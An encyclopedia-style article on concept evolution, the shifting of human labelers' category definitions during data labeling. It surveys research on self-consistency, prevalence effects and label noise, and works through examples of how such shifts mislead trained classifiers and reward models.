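# Concept evolution: how labelers change their idea of a category while labeling data

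## What concept evolution is

Concept evolution is a change in a person's idea of a category while that person is labeling examples of it. Many machine learning systems learn categories from such labels, and a labeler whose idea shifts partway through can give two similar items opposite labels without making a slip on either. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) introduced the term in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*. They used "concept" to mean the abstract notion of the class that the person is labeling for, such as spam email or travel-related web pages. The University of Cambridge's *IWML Lecture 5*, a set of lecture notes that draws closely on the 2014 paper, describes concept evolution more fully as the labeler's process of "defining and refining" a concept in their mind. This covers both a labeler who starts with a clear rule and later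 changes it, and one who has no view on some kind of item until such an item turns up.

A labeler is anyone who assigns labels, ratings or preferences to data, such as a crowdworker, a neurologist grading videos of patients, or an engineer building a filter for her own mail. The target concept is the category the labeler has in mind when deciding a case. Kulesza and colleagues studied how this concept shifts in jobs such as sorting web pages. People now also judge language models' answers, and it is much less clear how far such shifts explain the contradictions in those judgments.

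### Learning from labels

In supervised learning, a program receives examples with the right answers and fits a rule that reproduces those answers. For a spam filter, the examples are emails and the answers are labels, spam or not spam. The program represents each email by measurable features, such as the words in it, and adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The labels are its only information about what "spam" means. The usual assumption is that a single function *c*, the target concept, determines the labels in the whole dataset, so that each item *x* has the label *y* = *c*(*x*), apart from some random error. In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) point out that traditional machine learning treats the target concept as fixed in this way and lets the labels define it.

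In practice, labeling is more of a cycle than a single step completed before training. Simard and colleagues describe a typical product group, in which the owner of the problem writes a guideline (the written instructions that tell labelers how to decide cases), sends out perhaps 50,000 examples for labeling, and then reviews the results. If the guideline is wrong or the examples are unsuitable, the owner starts again. Each cycle, including a trial of the model on real traffic, typically takes weeks.

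Interactive machine learning shortens the cycle to minutes or seconds. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of Crayons, a system that Fails and Olsen built in 2003 for separating an object in an image from its background. The user paints a few strokes to mark pixels that belong to a hand, for example. Crayons trains a classifier on those pixels and overlays its predictions on the whole image. If the predictions are wrong along the edges of the hand, the user paints more strokes there, and Crayons trains again. Each new batch of labels therefore depends on the model's last output. In a related method, active learning, the program picks the next item for the person to label, often the one on which the model is least certain.

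These loops reduce the number of labels needed, but they also affect the labeler. Amershi and colleagues report that music students who used Wekinator, a system for training gesture-controlled instruments, sometimes adjusted their goals to fit what the model could learn. Some people who taught a robot by answering its constant questions said afterwards that they had lost track of what they were teaching. Choosing items for their value to the program can also make the questions harder. According to University of Cambridge notes on Assess MS, a project in which neurologists graded videos of patients with multiple sclerosis, the researchers found that picking videos for maximum information gain worked poorly for human labelers, because people find it easier to tell very different videos apart than similar ones. A loop that keeps returning to hard cases gives the labeler many chances to rethink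 the category.

### One labeler and the cats

In the conference keynote *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, Amershi (2016) illustrated ordinary labeling with a screen that shows the question "Is this a Cat?" and two bins, Cat and Not Cat, each with a running count. A labeler might work through three hundred pictures on such a screen.

Suppose a labeler is sorting pictures into Cat and Not Cat. The first picture is a tabby on a sofa, and the labeler puts it in Cat, along with the next several house cats. Picture 20 is a lion. The labeler had never considered whether lions count, but puts it in Cat because lions belong to the cat family. The labeler has now made a rule, and the screen has no place to write it down. Picture 45 is a cartoon cat. The labeler guesses that the classifier should find real animals and chooses Not Cat, which creates a second unwritten rule.

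By picture 110, the labeler has seen dozens of pets and has come to think the job is about pets, so when a tiger appears, the labeler marks it Not Cat. The target concept has narrowed, but the lion from picture 20 is still labeled Cat. At picture 200, another cartoon cat appears. The labeler no longer remembers the earlier one, sees whiskers and pointed ears, and labels the new one Cat.

The finished dataset now has a lion labeled as a cat, a tiger labeled as not a cat, and one cartoon under each label. The labeler revised the rule about big cats and forgot the rule about cartoons. Forgetting the rule also changed the concept, because nothing else settled whether cartoons counted, so the labeler had to decide again and decided differently. In a summary, Amershi also treats recall as part of the problem, crediting structured labeling (an interface in which people sort items into named, revisable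 groups inside each label) with helping people remember their decisions.

It is also unclear which labels are wrong. The lion's label is an error only under the later rule. If the labeler decides at picture 280 that big cats belong after all, the lion's label becomes correct again and the tiger's needs changing. The labeler looked carefully and answered in good faith at every step.

The two-bin screen does not update old labels to match the labeler's new rule. Simard and colleagues describe someone building a classifier for gardening web pages who first labels botanical gardens as positive and later decides they are negative. They call the relabeling a huge burden. Part of the burden is finding the affected items, which is much harder when the rule is unwritten. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes a method for revised written definitions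 in which a program relabels the items that the new definition settles exactly, and people review only a selection of the ambiguous ones. Our labeler's rule about big cats was never written down, so a program has no revised text to apply, and somebody must go back through the bins by eye.

The cat example is made up, but the effect is not rare. In one retest, machine learning experts labeled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and contradicted their own earlier labels on nearly a fifth of them.

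### Drift, error, fatigue and disagreement

Several other processes also produce contradictory labels, and the cat job helps to tell them apart. In the notation above, concept evolution replaces the single function *c* with *c*ₜ, where *t* is the point in the job at which the labeler reached the item. The pictures don't change, so picture 20 would show the same lion if the labeler saw it again.

Concept drift is a change over time in the data, or in how the data relate to the right label, whatever the labeler thinks. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes it as a change in how features relate to labels between a model's training and its use. The example in the Cambridge notes is a news recommender. A reader's idea of an interesting story may stay the same for years while the news changes daily, so a model trained on last spring's stories becomes outdated.

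Concept evolution and concept drift can be indistinguishable to a learning algorithm, since in both cases similar inputs carry different labels at different times. Broad definitions of drift even include changes in personal interests among its causes. The distinction matters because methods for concept drift commonly discard or down-weight older data. That is reasonable when the world has changed, but in the cat job it would throw away a hundred early tabbies, labeled correctly under every rule the labeler ever held, to remove one lion. It would also favor the newer label wherever two conflict, even though the newer of the two cartoon labels came from a lapse of memory. According to the notes, Kulesza and colleagues complained that no drift method helps people refine their own idea of the category, which drifting data may well make harder.

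Researchers who study data streams, where items arrive continuously and the model must keep up, also use the term "concept evolution", but they mean the appearance of a new class in the data. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) uses the term this way and found that only eight of 52 studies dealt with it. The methods are geometric. One algorithm groups incoming items into small clusters, measures how far a new cluster lies from the known ones, and uses a threshold to decide whether it represents drift in an existing class or a new class. These methods don't consider changes in the labeler's thinking, but a search for the term returns papers on both meanings.

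Careless error is simpler. The labeler means to click Not Cat but clicks Cat, and would correct the label at once on seeing it again. Google's *Datasets*, a guide for practitioners, warns that human-made data are prone to errors and need quality control. A slip conflicts with the rule the labeler held at that moment, whereas the lion's label agreed with the rule held when it was given. Slips can also happen on any picture, even one of a tabby, while contradictions from concept evolution cluster around particular kinds of item.

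Fatigue is harder to distinguish from concept evolution because it also increases as the job goes on. The neurologists in Assess MS spent an entire workday, sometimes two, labeling short clips without a break from the task. A difference between their early and late labels could come from fatigue or from a changed concept, and the order of the labels isn't enough to tell which. Asking the labeler again after a night's sleep would help. If they still reject lions, fatigue was probably not the only cause.

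Two labelers can also disagree when neither changes their concept, for example if one always includes lions in the category and the other never does. Inter-labeler agreement is how often different labelers give the same item the same label, while self-consistency is how often one labeler gives the same item the same label on two occasions. According to the Cambridge notes, medical researchers ask about self-consistency more often than computer scientists do, because a clinician may well assess the same patient twice. If each picture gets one label from one member of a large pool, nobody can tell whether the labels for a lion and a tiger conflict because two people differed or because one person's concept changed.

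Practitioners have tended to treat contradiction of either kind as poor work. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) disputes the common assumption that disagreement is noise from biased or inept labelers and should be removed. In *Revolt*, Chang, Amershi and Kamar (2017) say that incomplete or ambiguous guidelines lead people to interpret a concept differently. Screening out "bad" workers does not solve this problem and can mean rejecting honest work. A labeler whose concept evolves may also have honest work rejected if an employer counts every mismatch between earlier and later labels as a mistake.

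### Where the idea came from

The idea that categories shift as people use them was familiar in other fields well before 2014. Kulesza and colleagues cited research on sensemaking, the work of organizing a mass of information to answer a question. *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking* (1993), by Russell, Stefik, Pirolli and Card, describes people who set up a scheme of categories, try to fit their material into it, and change the scheme when too much is left over. Kulesza and colleagues also cited work from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where researchers depend on human judgments of whether a document is relevant. Borlund's 2003 review of that literature treats relevance as something with many dimensions that can change during a search.

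The Cambridge notes trace machine learning's different view of labeling to a statistical tradition in which a natural law underlies the data, observation adds noise, and the modeler tries to recover the law. The labeler's job is then to supply "ground truth". The active learning literature reflects this assumption by calling the labeler an oracle. *The Exploratory Labeling Assistant*, which describes a tool for analysts who work out their categories as they read a collection of documents, objects that active learning methods assume a set of labels defined in advance.

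The assumption of a fixed truth holds fairly well for some tasks. Few people change their minds about what a 7 looks like. But according to the Cambridge notes, even MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, looks objective partly because its makers left out ambiguous shapes and things that are not digits. How well the assumption holds probably depends on how many borderline items a job includes and whether anything besides the labeler's own judgment could settle them.

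Much of the work that uses the term in this sense comes from one circle of researchers. Amershi co-authored *Machine Teaching*, *Revolt* and the 2014 paper, and gave the keynote with the cats. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker support for the idea than agreement among unconnected researchers would be, though the overlap doesn't count against the idea.

### Preference pairs and reward models

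A language model is a program that continues the text it receives, and people also use labels to train it, often in the form of comparisons. A labeler reads a prompt and two responses from a model and records which response is better. The prompt, responses and recorded choice form a preference pair. Developers use many such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which assigns any response a score *r*. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a labeler prefers response A to response B at 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives A about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as the model can. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes high-scoring kinds of response more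 likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs. The basic version of either method assumes that one scoring function underlies all the recorded choices, much as one function *c* underlay the cat labels. The target concept is now the labeler's idea of a better response.

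## How much labelers' categories shift, and why

The simplest way to find out whether a labeler's category has changed is to have them label the same items twice. Kulesza and colleagues did this in the four-week retest mentioned earlier, with nine machine learning experts and 200 web pages. Self-consistency averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, according to Amershi's keynote. The average expert reversed about 37 of the 200 labels, and one standard deviation either side of that average gives a range of about 23 to 50.

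Misclicks alone could produce reversals, even if no expert's target concept changed. Suppose each expert held one fixed idea of the category and misclicked on a share *e* of the pages in each session. The two labels for a page then conflict when exactly one of them is a misclick, which has probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). For this to equal 18.3%, an expert would have had to misclick on about one page in ten in both sessions, which seems high for people who know what bad labels do to a classifier. The direction of the reversals is better evidence that concepts changed. By a chi-square test of symmetry, the labels of six of the nine experts changed significantly, which misclicks alone would rarely cause.

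### Scoring a repeated label

The 81.7% is raw agreement, not corrected for chance, so how impressive it is depends on how common the category is. A labeler who marks almost every page No will agree with themselves on almost every page, even if they mark a different few pages Yes each time.

Cohen's kappa adjusts raw agreement for chance. The formula is κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the labeler used Yes and No as often as they did but assigned them to pages at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. A labeler who says Yes to 40% of the pages in both sessions would match themselves by chance on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of them, so raw agreement of 81.5% gives a kappa of 0.61. For a labeler who says Yes to only 10%, chance agreement is 82%, so the same raw agreement gives a kappa just below 0.

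Neither self-consistency nor kappa measures which way the labels moved. With two labels, the symmetry statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), where *b* is the number of labels that go from No to Yes and *c* is the number that go from Yes to No. In one made-up example, an invented labeler reverses 37 of 200 labels. If 28 go from No to Yes and 9 go the other way, the statistic is 19²/37, or 9.8. Chance produces a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty and a value as high as 9.8 about twice in a thousand, so this labeler's category has almost certainly grown. If the split is 19 and 18, the statistic is 1/37, or 0.03, and there is no sign of a shift. Self-consistency is 81.5% in both cases. If 60 pages got Yes both times, kappa is 0.62 for the first split and 0.61 for the second. With 37 reversals, the most even split that counts as significant is 25 to 12.

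Slips rarely pass this test because the same misclick causes a change in one direction if it happens in the first session and in the opposite direction if it happens in the second. These changes balance on average as long as the labeler's error rates stay the same between sessions, even if the labeler misses members of the category more often than they include non-members. At the usual 5% threshold, fewer than one expert in nine should have passed by chance.

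However, the test can miss concept changes that add about as many items to a category as they remove. Suppose a labeler comes back after four weeks, drops 18 lions from Cat and adds 19 cartoon cats. The labeler has completely reversed two rules, but the statistic is only 0.03, the same as if careless clicking had produced those counts. The three experts whose labels showed no significant asymmetry may therefore have changed their concepts too. To find out, someone would have to read the pages whose labels were reversed and sort them by kind, to see whether all the pages of one kind had moved together.

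The test can also overstate a shift because it counts every reversed label as a separate event. If an expert made one decision about travel blogs that changed the labels of 28 pages, the test would count 28 events even though the expert changed their mind only once. An expert who forgot an earlier decision and made a new one more or less at random would also produce a significant result if the change affected many pages. The six significant results are therefore good evidence that labels changed in groups, as one would expect if experts changed their rules, but weaker evidence that experts tend to broaden or narrow their categories over time.

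A retest also doesn't show when the change happened. An expert may have revised the category partway through the first session, during the four weeks away, or on seeing the pages again. The position of the reversed pages in the first session would help narrow this down. If the expert settled on a rule halfway through that session and kept it, most of the reversals should be on pages labeled before that point. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of identifying social influence techniques in texts, uses a design better suited to the question. Its labelers coded the same texts before and after the main phase of labeling, so that phase fell between the two sets of labels.

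### Self-consistency in language tasks

Few researchers working with language data check whether labelers agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found 56 that reported this kind of consistency. They acknowledge that many of the 80,000 had no use for such a measure, but 56 is still very few. More than half of the 56 dealt with machine translation. Most of those that stated the time between labelings had repeated the items within a single session, when labelers may remember their earlier answers.

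Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own retest. They recruited 30 crowdworkers, and 16 of them completed four tasks twice, two weeks apart. Each task had 50 items. The workers judged whether a text was offensive; whether its sentiment was positive, negative or objective; whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither; and whether an expression referred to anything.

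| Task | Same labeler, two weeks apart | Two different labelers |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Whether an expression refers | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

An earlier study of hate speech by Abercrombie and others found almost the same average self-agreement, 74.5%, over a comparable interval and on the same recruitment platform. In the four-task experiment, the most consistent of the 16 workers agreed with themselves on 81.5% of items and the least consistent on 67.5%. This range is too narrow for a few careless workers to account for the experiment's average.

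The two columns of the table are also closer than one might expect. Two workers disagreed with each other about 33% of the time, and a single worker disagreed with themselves about 26% of the time. If all workers had held the same views and each label were a noisy draw from those views, the two rates would be equal. By this rough estimate, about three-quarters of the disagreement between workers would have occurred even if their views had not differed.

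These figures probably overstate how much labelers' judgments shift in an ordinary dataset, because Abercrombie and colleagues picked items on which the original labelers had disagreed. This choice of items is also a reason not to rank their crowdworkers below the nine experts, who labeled different material and had twice as long between sessions.

They had hoped that comparing agreement between labelers with each labeler's self-consistency would show why labels vary. If labelers disagreed with each other but each was self-consistent, the item was probably a matter of opinion; if no one was self-consistent, it was probably ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two postdoctoral researchers classed the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their agreement with each other was low, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final classes did not predict either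 kind of agreement among the labelers. Low self-consistency can therefore have several causes, and reading the item doesn't reveal which one applies.

One group in their scheme is especially relevant to concept evolution: items on which labelers agree with each other but not with their own earlier labels. They expected few such items, and 9% fell into this group. They suggested that an exception could occur when values change across a population, as they did after #MeToo. A similar change seems possible on a smaller scale in any job where all the labelers see the same items in the same order and respond to surprising ones by revising their categories in the same way.

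Labelers also reject some of their own labels when asked to review them. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), labelers judged whether one sentence followed from another, gave reasons, and later checked their own labels and reasons. Inter-labeler agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows for more than two labelers), rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after this check, and to 0.69 after they had checked one another's. The rejected labels therefore accounted for part of the original disagreement. The paper counts them as errors, but a labeler who had changed their mind would have rejected them too, so these errors probably include revised concepts as well as slips.

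Two studies from autumn 2026 found very different amounts of shift. In one, *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert marked up the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The documents are formulaic, so the expert labeled the same phrases again weeks or months later, with no record of the earlier decisions. The repeated labels matched 99.3% of the time for parts of speech and every time for which word depends on which. The paper calls these figures an upper bound on consistency, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label the same way.

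*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) is at the other end of the range, with an expert reader who often disagreed with their own earlier labels. The reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as disruption, negotiation or return. They did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the readings, measured by kappa, was 0.47 to 0.73 for where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their functions. The reader had devised the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the low agreement.

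In two of the myths, however, the reader's changes had a pattern. The repeated readings followed much the same functions, but each function tended to start one step earlier or later than before. These one-step shifts occurred about 2.5 times as often as expected by chance in one myth and 1.8 times as often in the other. It looks as if the reader kept the same categories but moved their boundaries. Shvets noticed the pattern before designing the test for it, and the data come from one person, so it still needs to be confirmed.

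The Latin expert applied established grammatical conventions to stock phrases, while the myth reader had seven category names without definitions and texts with no accepted division into episodes. How much a category shifts seems to depend heavily on how much the labeler has to decide.

### Forgotten rules

Labelers usually keep their decisions about unclear cases only in memory, as with the lost ruling on cartoon cats. If forgetting matters generally, labelers should become less consistent with themselves as the gap between labeling an item and relabeling it grows. Abercrombie and colleagues found two studies that tested this. Li and colleagues (2010) had people match the words of a sentence to the words of its translation and repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month, and consistency fell steadily as the gap grew. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had people repeat ratings on a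 scale after gaps of a few minutes to a few days, and found more contradictions at longer gaps.

These results could mean that labelers forget their rules, but they could also come from labelers forgetting their earlier answers. After five minutes, a labeler may remember an item and repeat the answer without judging it again. As that memory fades, self-consistency drops toward its true level even if the labeler's rules haven't changed. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show a new item of the same kind, such as a different cartoon cat. The labeler can't recall an answer to a picture they have never seen, so a contradiction would have to come from the rule.

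Forgetting an earlier decision makes labels inconsistent only if the labeler could decide differently the next time. The Latin expert presumably forgot many decisions but kept reaching the same answer because the grammar determined it. Writing the rules down helps, but *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) argues that definitions detailed enough to settle most borderline cases exceed a person's working memory, so labels drift anyway.

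Labels also seem to depend closely on labelers' reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), two labelers who gave the same type of reason for a judgment about a pair of sentences were highly likely to choose the same label. If this also holds for one person at two different times, a labeler who could look up why they excluded the first cartoon would probably exclude the next one.

### The items that came before

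Even a labeler with a perfect memory judges each item against the ones around it. A mildly rude comment seems harsh after ten polite ones and tame after ten vicious ones. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) points out that psychologists have long known of this, which they call a contrast effect. It cites a 2016 paper by Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, which found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were slightly more likely to decide one way after having just decided the other way. Judgments can also shift toward the previous case. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner found in 2006 that gymnastics judges scored a routine higher when it followed a good one.

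Such effects produce contradictory labels without a lasting change in the category. If the items come in random order, the effects distort labels in both directions, so the symmetry test usually won't detect them. A retest can also hide them if it presents the items in the same order as the first session, because the same neighbor distorts the same item twice and the labeler looks consistent. Shuffling the items for the second session avoids this.

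The order of items matters more when the mix of items changes permanently partway through the job, because the context then shifts in one direction and the category's boundary may shift with it.

### Rare members and wider categories

In Levari and colleagues' first experiment, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, each on screen for half a second, and said whether each dot was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share was 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps to 6%, where it stayed from trial 351 to the end.

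The students who saw a steady mix judged the last 200 dots much as they had judged the first 200. By the end, the students for whom blue became rare were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, mostly in the middle of the range, where color is a matter of judgment. Levari and colleagues named this tendency to widen a category as its members become rarer "prevalence-induced concept change."

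Four more experiments with dots tested whether the shift could be prevented. In one, with 39 students, the experimenters told the affected group that blue dots would become less common, but the category still widened. In another, with 91 students, they asked some participants to answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and offered some of these a $10 bonus if they were among the five most consistent. The category widened in every group where blue became rare. The regression coefficient for the difference from the group where blue stayed equally common was 22.0 for students with no special instruction, 27.8 for those with the instruction alone and 15.3 for those with the instruction and the chance of a bonus. Taken at face value, the instruction and bonus together reduced the shift by about a third, while the instruction alone did not reduce it. This suggests that adding a line to labelers'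 instructions is unlikely to fix the problem.

In an experiment with 37 students, abruptly cutting the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% produced the same shift in what students called blue as cutting it gradually. When the experimenters instead raised the share from 6% to 50% for 22 other students, their category of blue shrank.

Two further experiments used faces and study proposals instead of dots. In one, 48 students judged whether 800 computer-generated faces looked threatening. As threatening faces became rare, the students began to judge milder faces as threatening. In the other, participants acted as members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed studies. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Of the seven experiments, this one is closest to real labeling because the items are texts and the category is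 abstract.

Researchers dispute what changes in these people. The ethics result makes tired eyes an unlikely explanation, and the researchers who ran the experiments prefer to say that the concept itself expanded. Allen Parducci's range–frequency model, from 1965, offers a less dramatic explanation. In this model, a person's rating of an item is a compromise between its position in the range of items seen and its rank among them. A dot exactly halfway between the purplest and the bluest is bluer than 50% of the dots when the mix is even, but bluer than 94% of them when only 6% come from the blue half. With equal weights on range and rank, its blueness score rises from 0.50 to 0.72, and the dot that now scores 0.50 is about 35% of the way from the purplest to the bluest. This can happen without any change in the person's idea of blue, because they are rating each dot relative to the others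 they have seen.

*When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how people detect fake identity documents, offers another explanation. After a long run of No answers, observers treat the imbalance in their own answers as feedback and become more willing to answer Yes. The forewarning should have stopped a deliberate adjustment, because observers knew that Yes answers ought to become scarce, but an automatic adjustment could persist despite it.

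Under all three accounts, the dataset ends up with opposite labels for similar items seen early and late. But a labeler whose concept has really expanded should keep the late label when they see the item alone the next day, while one who was judging items against each other or evening out their answers should go back to the early label.

Before Levari and colleagues, most research on rare targets had found the opposite effect. People who search X-rays or luggage for something rare usually become less willing to report it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of cancerous cells in blood samples, compares the two results and cites evidence that which one occurs depends on feedback. Rarity makes people stricter when they learn after each answer whether they were right, but it can make them more lenient when they don't.

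*How one block of trials influences the next*, the largest test of the lenient half of this pattern, supports it only weakly. Online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. With feedback, low prevalence made them stricter, as in earlier work. Without feedback, the effect was in the direction that Levari and colleagues reported, but it was weak and not statistically significant. Expertise made no detectable difference, though the measure of expertise was crude. After a block of rare targets with feedback, the volunteers stayed stricter in the next block.

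Most labelers work without feedback, because nobody would pay for labels if the right answers were already known. So if a shortage of positives changes their categories at all, it should usually widen them. An employer who mixes in test items with known answers and reports each mistake may be narrowing them instead. Since habits carry over between blocks, a labeler who starts with a batch containing few positives may apply an altered standard to the next.

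Changing prevalence is a poor explanation for the nine experts' reversals, because they saw the same 200 pages in both sessions. The students in the steady groups kept the same boundary over as many as 1,000 judgments, so repetition alone apparently doesn't move a familiar category when the mix is constant. But the students' dots differed only in how blue they were, while web pages come in different types, and an expert may reach page 150 and find a type that no earlier decision covers. Forgotten rules and new types of page therefore seem likelier causes of the experts' reversals than changing prevalence, though the retest can't confirm this.

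### When a learner picks the items

Active learning deliberately changes the mix of examples a labeler sees. If the results of the experiments with dots carry over to labeling, this could also shift the labeler's idea of the category, though the direction of the shift is less obvious than it seems.

Suppose 5% of web pages belong to the category. In a random batch, about 5% of the pages the labeler sees will be members. If the learner then selects pages that it rates at about even odds, and its ratings are accurate, that share will rise to about half. This is similar to the experiment in which the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50% and the category shrank. So for a rare category, a learner that selects borderline cases should make the labeler stricter.

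When half of all pages belong to the category, the learner's selection hardly changes the share of members, but it removes the easy pages at both ends. If the learner shows only pages from 40% to 60% of the way along the original range, a page at 55%, which used to sit just above the middle, now sits three-quarters of the way up the range the labeler sees. In Parducci's model, that page begins to look like a clear member, and a page at 45% begins to look like a clear outsider. The labeler would grow more confident about cases that deserve doubt, and a symmetry test would miss the change because there would be no overall drift toward Yes or No.

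Many interactive systems display predictions, which a labeler may treat as feedback on whether their last answer was right. If these predictions work like the feedback in the skin-lesion study, they could make people stricter about rare targets and reverse the effect rarity would otherwise have.

Nobody appears to have tested any of this directly. Levari and colleagues fixed their schedules in advance, so the dots did not depend on the students' answers. A direct test would not be hard to run. Two groups would label the same few hundred pages, one in an order chosen by a learner and the other in shuffled order, with the model's predictions hidden from both. Both groups would also label a common set of randomly chosen pages before and after. If the first group's labels on the common set changed more, the learner's ordering would be the cause, because both groups would have labeled the same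 pages.

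## What shifting labels do to a trained model

Random contradictions in the labels usually average out if a model has enough training data. But contradictions from concept evolution cluster on particular kinds of items, so a few dozen labels can decide what the model learns about all items of that kind.

### Random flips

Suppose a labeler holds one fixed concept and misclicks on a share ρ of items, whatever the item shows. Take all the items that look alike to the model, and let *p* be the share of them that truly belong to the category. An item gets a positive label if it belongs and the labeler clicks correctly, or if it doesn't belong and the labeler misclicks. The observed share of positive labels is therefore

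(1 − ρ)*p* + ρ(1 − *p*) = (1 − 2ρ)*p* + ρ.

In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015), van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson credit this formula to Natarajan and others. When *p* is 0.5, the result is 0.5 for any ρ. At a flip rate ρ of 0.1, a group of images that is 90% cats gets 82% positive labels, and a group that is 20% cats gets 26%. Both shares move toward 50%, but neither crosses it as long as ρ is below 0.5. A model that gives each kind of item its more common label therefore gives the same answers as it would if trained on clean labels.

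A model trained on flipped labels needs more data. Flipping labels at rate ρ multiplies each group's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ρ, so the number of labels needed to tell which side of 50% a group is on grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². A flip rate of 0.1 requires about 1.6 times as many labels, 0.3 about 6 times and 0.4 about 25 times. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that deep networks trained on such labels approach the best possible classifier as the data grow, as long as the flip rate is below one half.

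Simple models are less safe from random label flips. Long and Servedio showed in 2010 that there is a dataset that a straight boundary separates perfectly until labels are flipped. With any rate of random flips above zero, standard ways of fitting a straight boundary to it do no better than guessing. According to van Rooyen and colleagues, one remedy is a model flexible enough to represent the best classifier, which needs more data. Another is to change the loss, the penalty that training minimizes. If the penalties for the two possible labels always add up to a constant *C*, and each label is flipped with probability ρ, the expected penalty is (1 − 2ρ) times the clean penalty, plus ρ*C*. When ρ is below ½, the model that minimizes the expected penalty with flips therefore also minimizes it without them. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes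 the same result for any number of classes, given unlimited data.

The protection also applies only to the 50% boundary. Suppose a clinic wants an alert whenever the chance of disease is above 25%. If each label has a 30% chance of being flipped, patients whose true chance of disease is 20% get positive labels 38% of the time, so a model trained on those labels raises an alert for all of them. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) uses these numbers to show that random flips can do harm when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

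Random flips in a test set are fairly harmless too. If a fraction ρ of the labels is flipped, a model with true error rate *e* has a measured error rate of (1 − 2ρ)*e* + ρ. With one label in ten flipped, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% appear to have 14% and 18%, so the better model still has the lower error rate. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that noisy labels are guaranteed to rank every pair of models correctly on every dataset only if all items have the same flip rate and all wrong labels are equally likely.

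### Fifty lions

Concept evolution breaks that condition. *On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) distinguishes noise that is uniform, noise whose rate depends on the item's true class, and noise whose rate depends on the item itself. Concept evolution produces the last type, because the change causes errors only on items where the old and new concepts disagree. Every label given to those items under the old concept is wrong by the standard of the new one.

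Suppose a labeler sorts 1,000 images into Cat and Not Cat, and 50 of them are lions spread evenly through the job. The labeler counts lions as cats for the first 600 images and not afterward, so 30 lions are labeled Cat and 20 Not Cat. By the final concept, 30 of the 1,000 labels (3%) are wrong. Errors at that rate would barely matter if they were random, but these are all on lions, where the error rate is 60%. The formula applies to each kind of item separately. No lion belongs to the final category, so *p* is 0 for lions, but the observed share of positive labels is 0.6, and the model learns to classify lions as cats.

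The model will be wrong about every lion. If it gets everything else right, its accuracy against the final concept is 95%, because lions are 5% of the images. On a test set labeled in the same way, three-fifths of the lions are also labeled Cat, so only the other two-fifths, or 2% of the images, count as errors and the model scores 98%. A model that had learned the final concept perfectly would score 97%, so anyone choosing between the two by test score would pick the worse model.

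Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help. Ten thousand images would give 300 lions labeled Cat and 200 labeled Not Cat, and the model would make the same mistake with more evidence behind it. What matters is when the labeler changed the rule:

| Labeler stops calling lions cats after | Lions labeled Cat / Not Cat | Model's rule | True loss | Loss on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
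| Image 200 | 10 / 40 | Lions are not cats | 0 points | 1 point |
| Image 400 | 20 / 30 | Lions are not cats | 0 points | 2 points |
| Image 600 | 30 / 20 | Lions are cats | 5 points | 2 points |
| Image 800 | 40 / 10 | Lions are cats | 5 points | 1 point |

The true loss rises from zero to 5 points when the labeler's change of rule moves from just before the middle of the job to just after it, but the loss measured on the test set is the same whether the change comes after image 400 or image 600. A very late change gives the most misleading result, because almost all the training and test labels then follow the old rule.

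Real models complicate these sums. Lions look a lot like house cats, so a model that cannot tell them apart may classify lions as cats even if the labeler changed the rule early. The lions labeled Not Cat may also lower the model's scores for large tabbies. Active learning could make things worse, because after 30 lions with the same label, the model would be confident about lions and would seldom select another for labeling. The labeler would then have few chances to teach it the new rule. The sums also assume that the owner wants the new concept, which is not always true.

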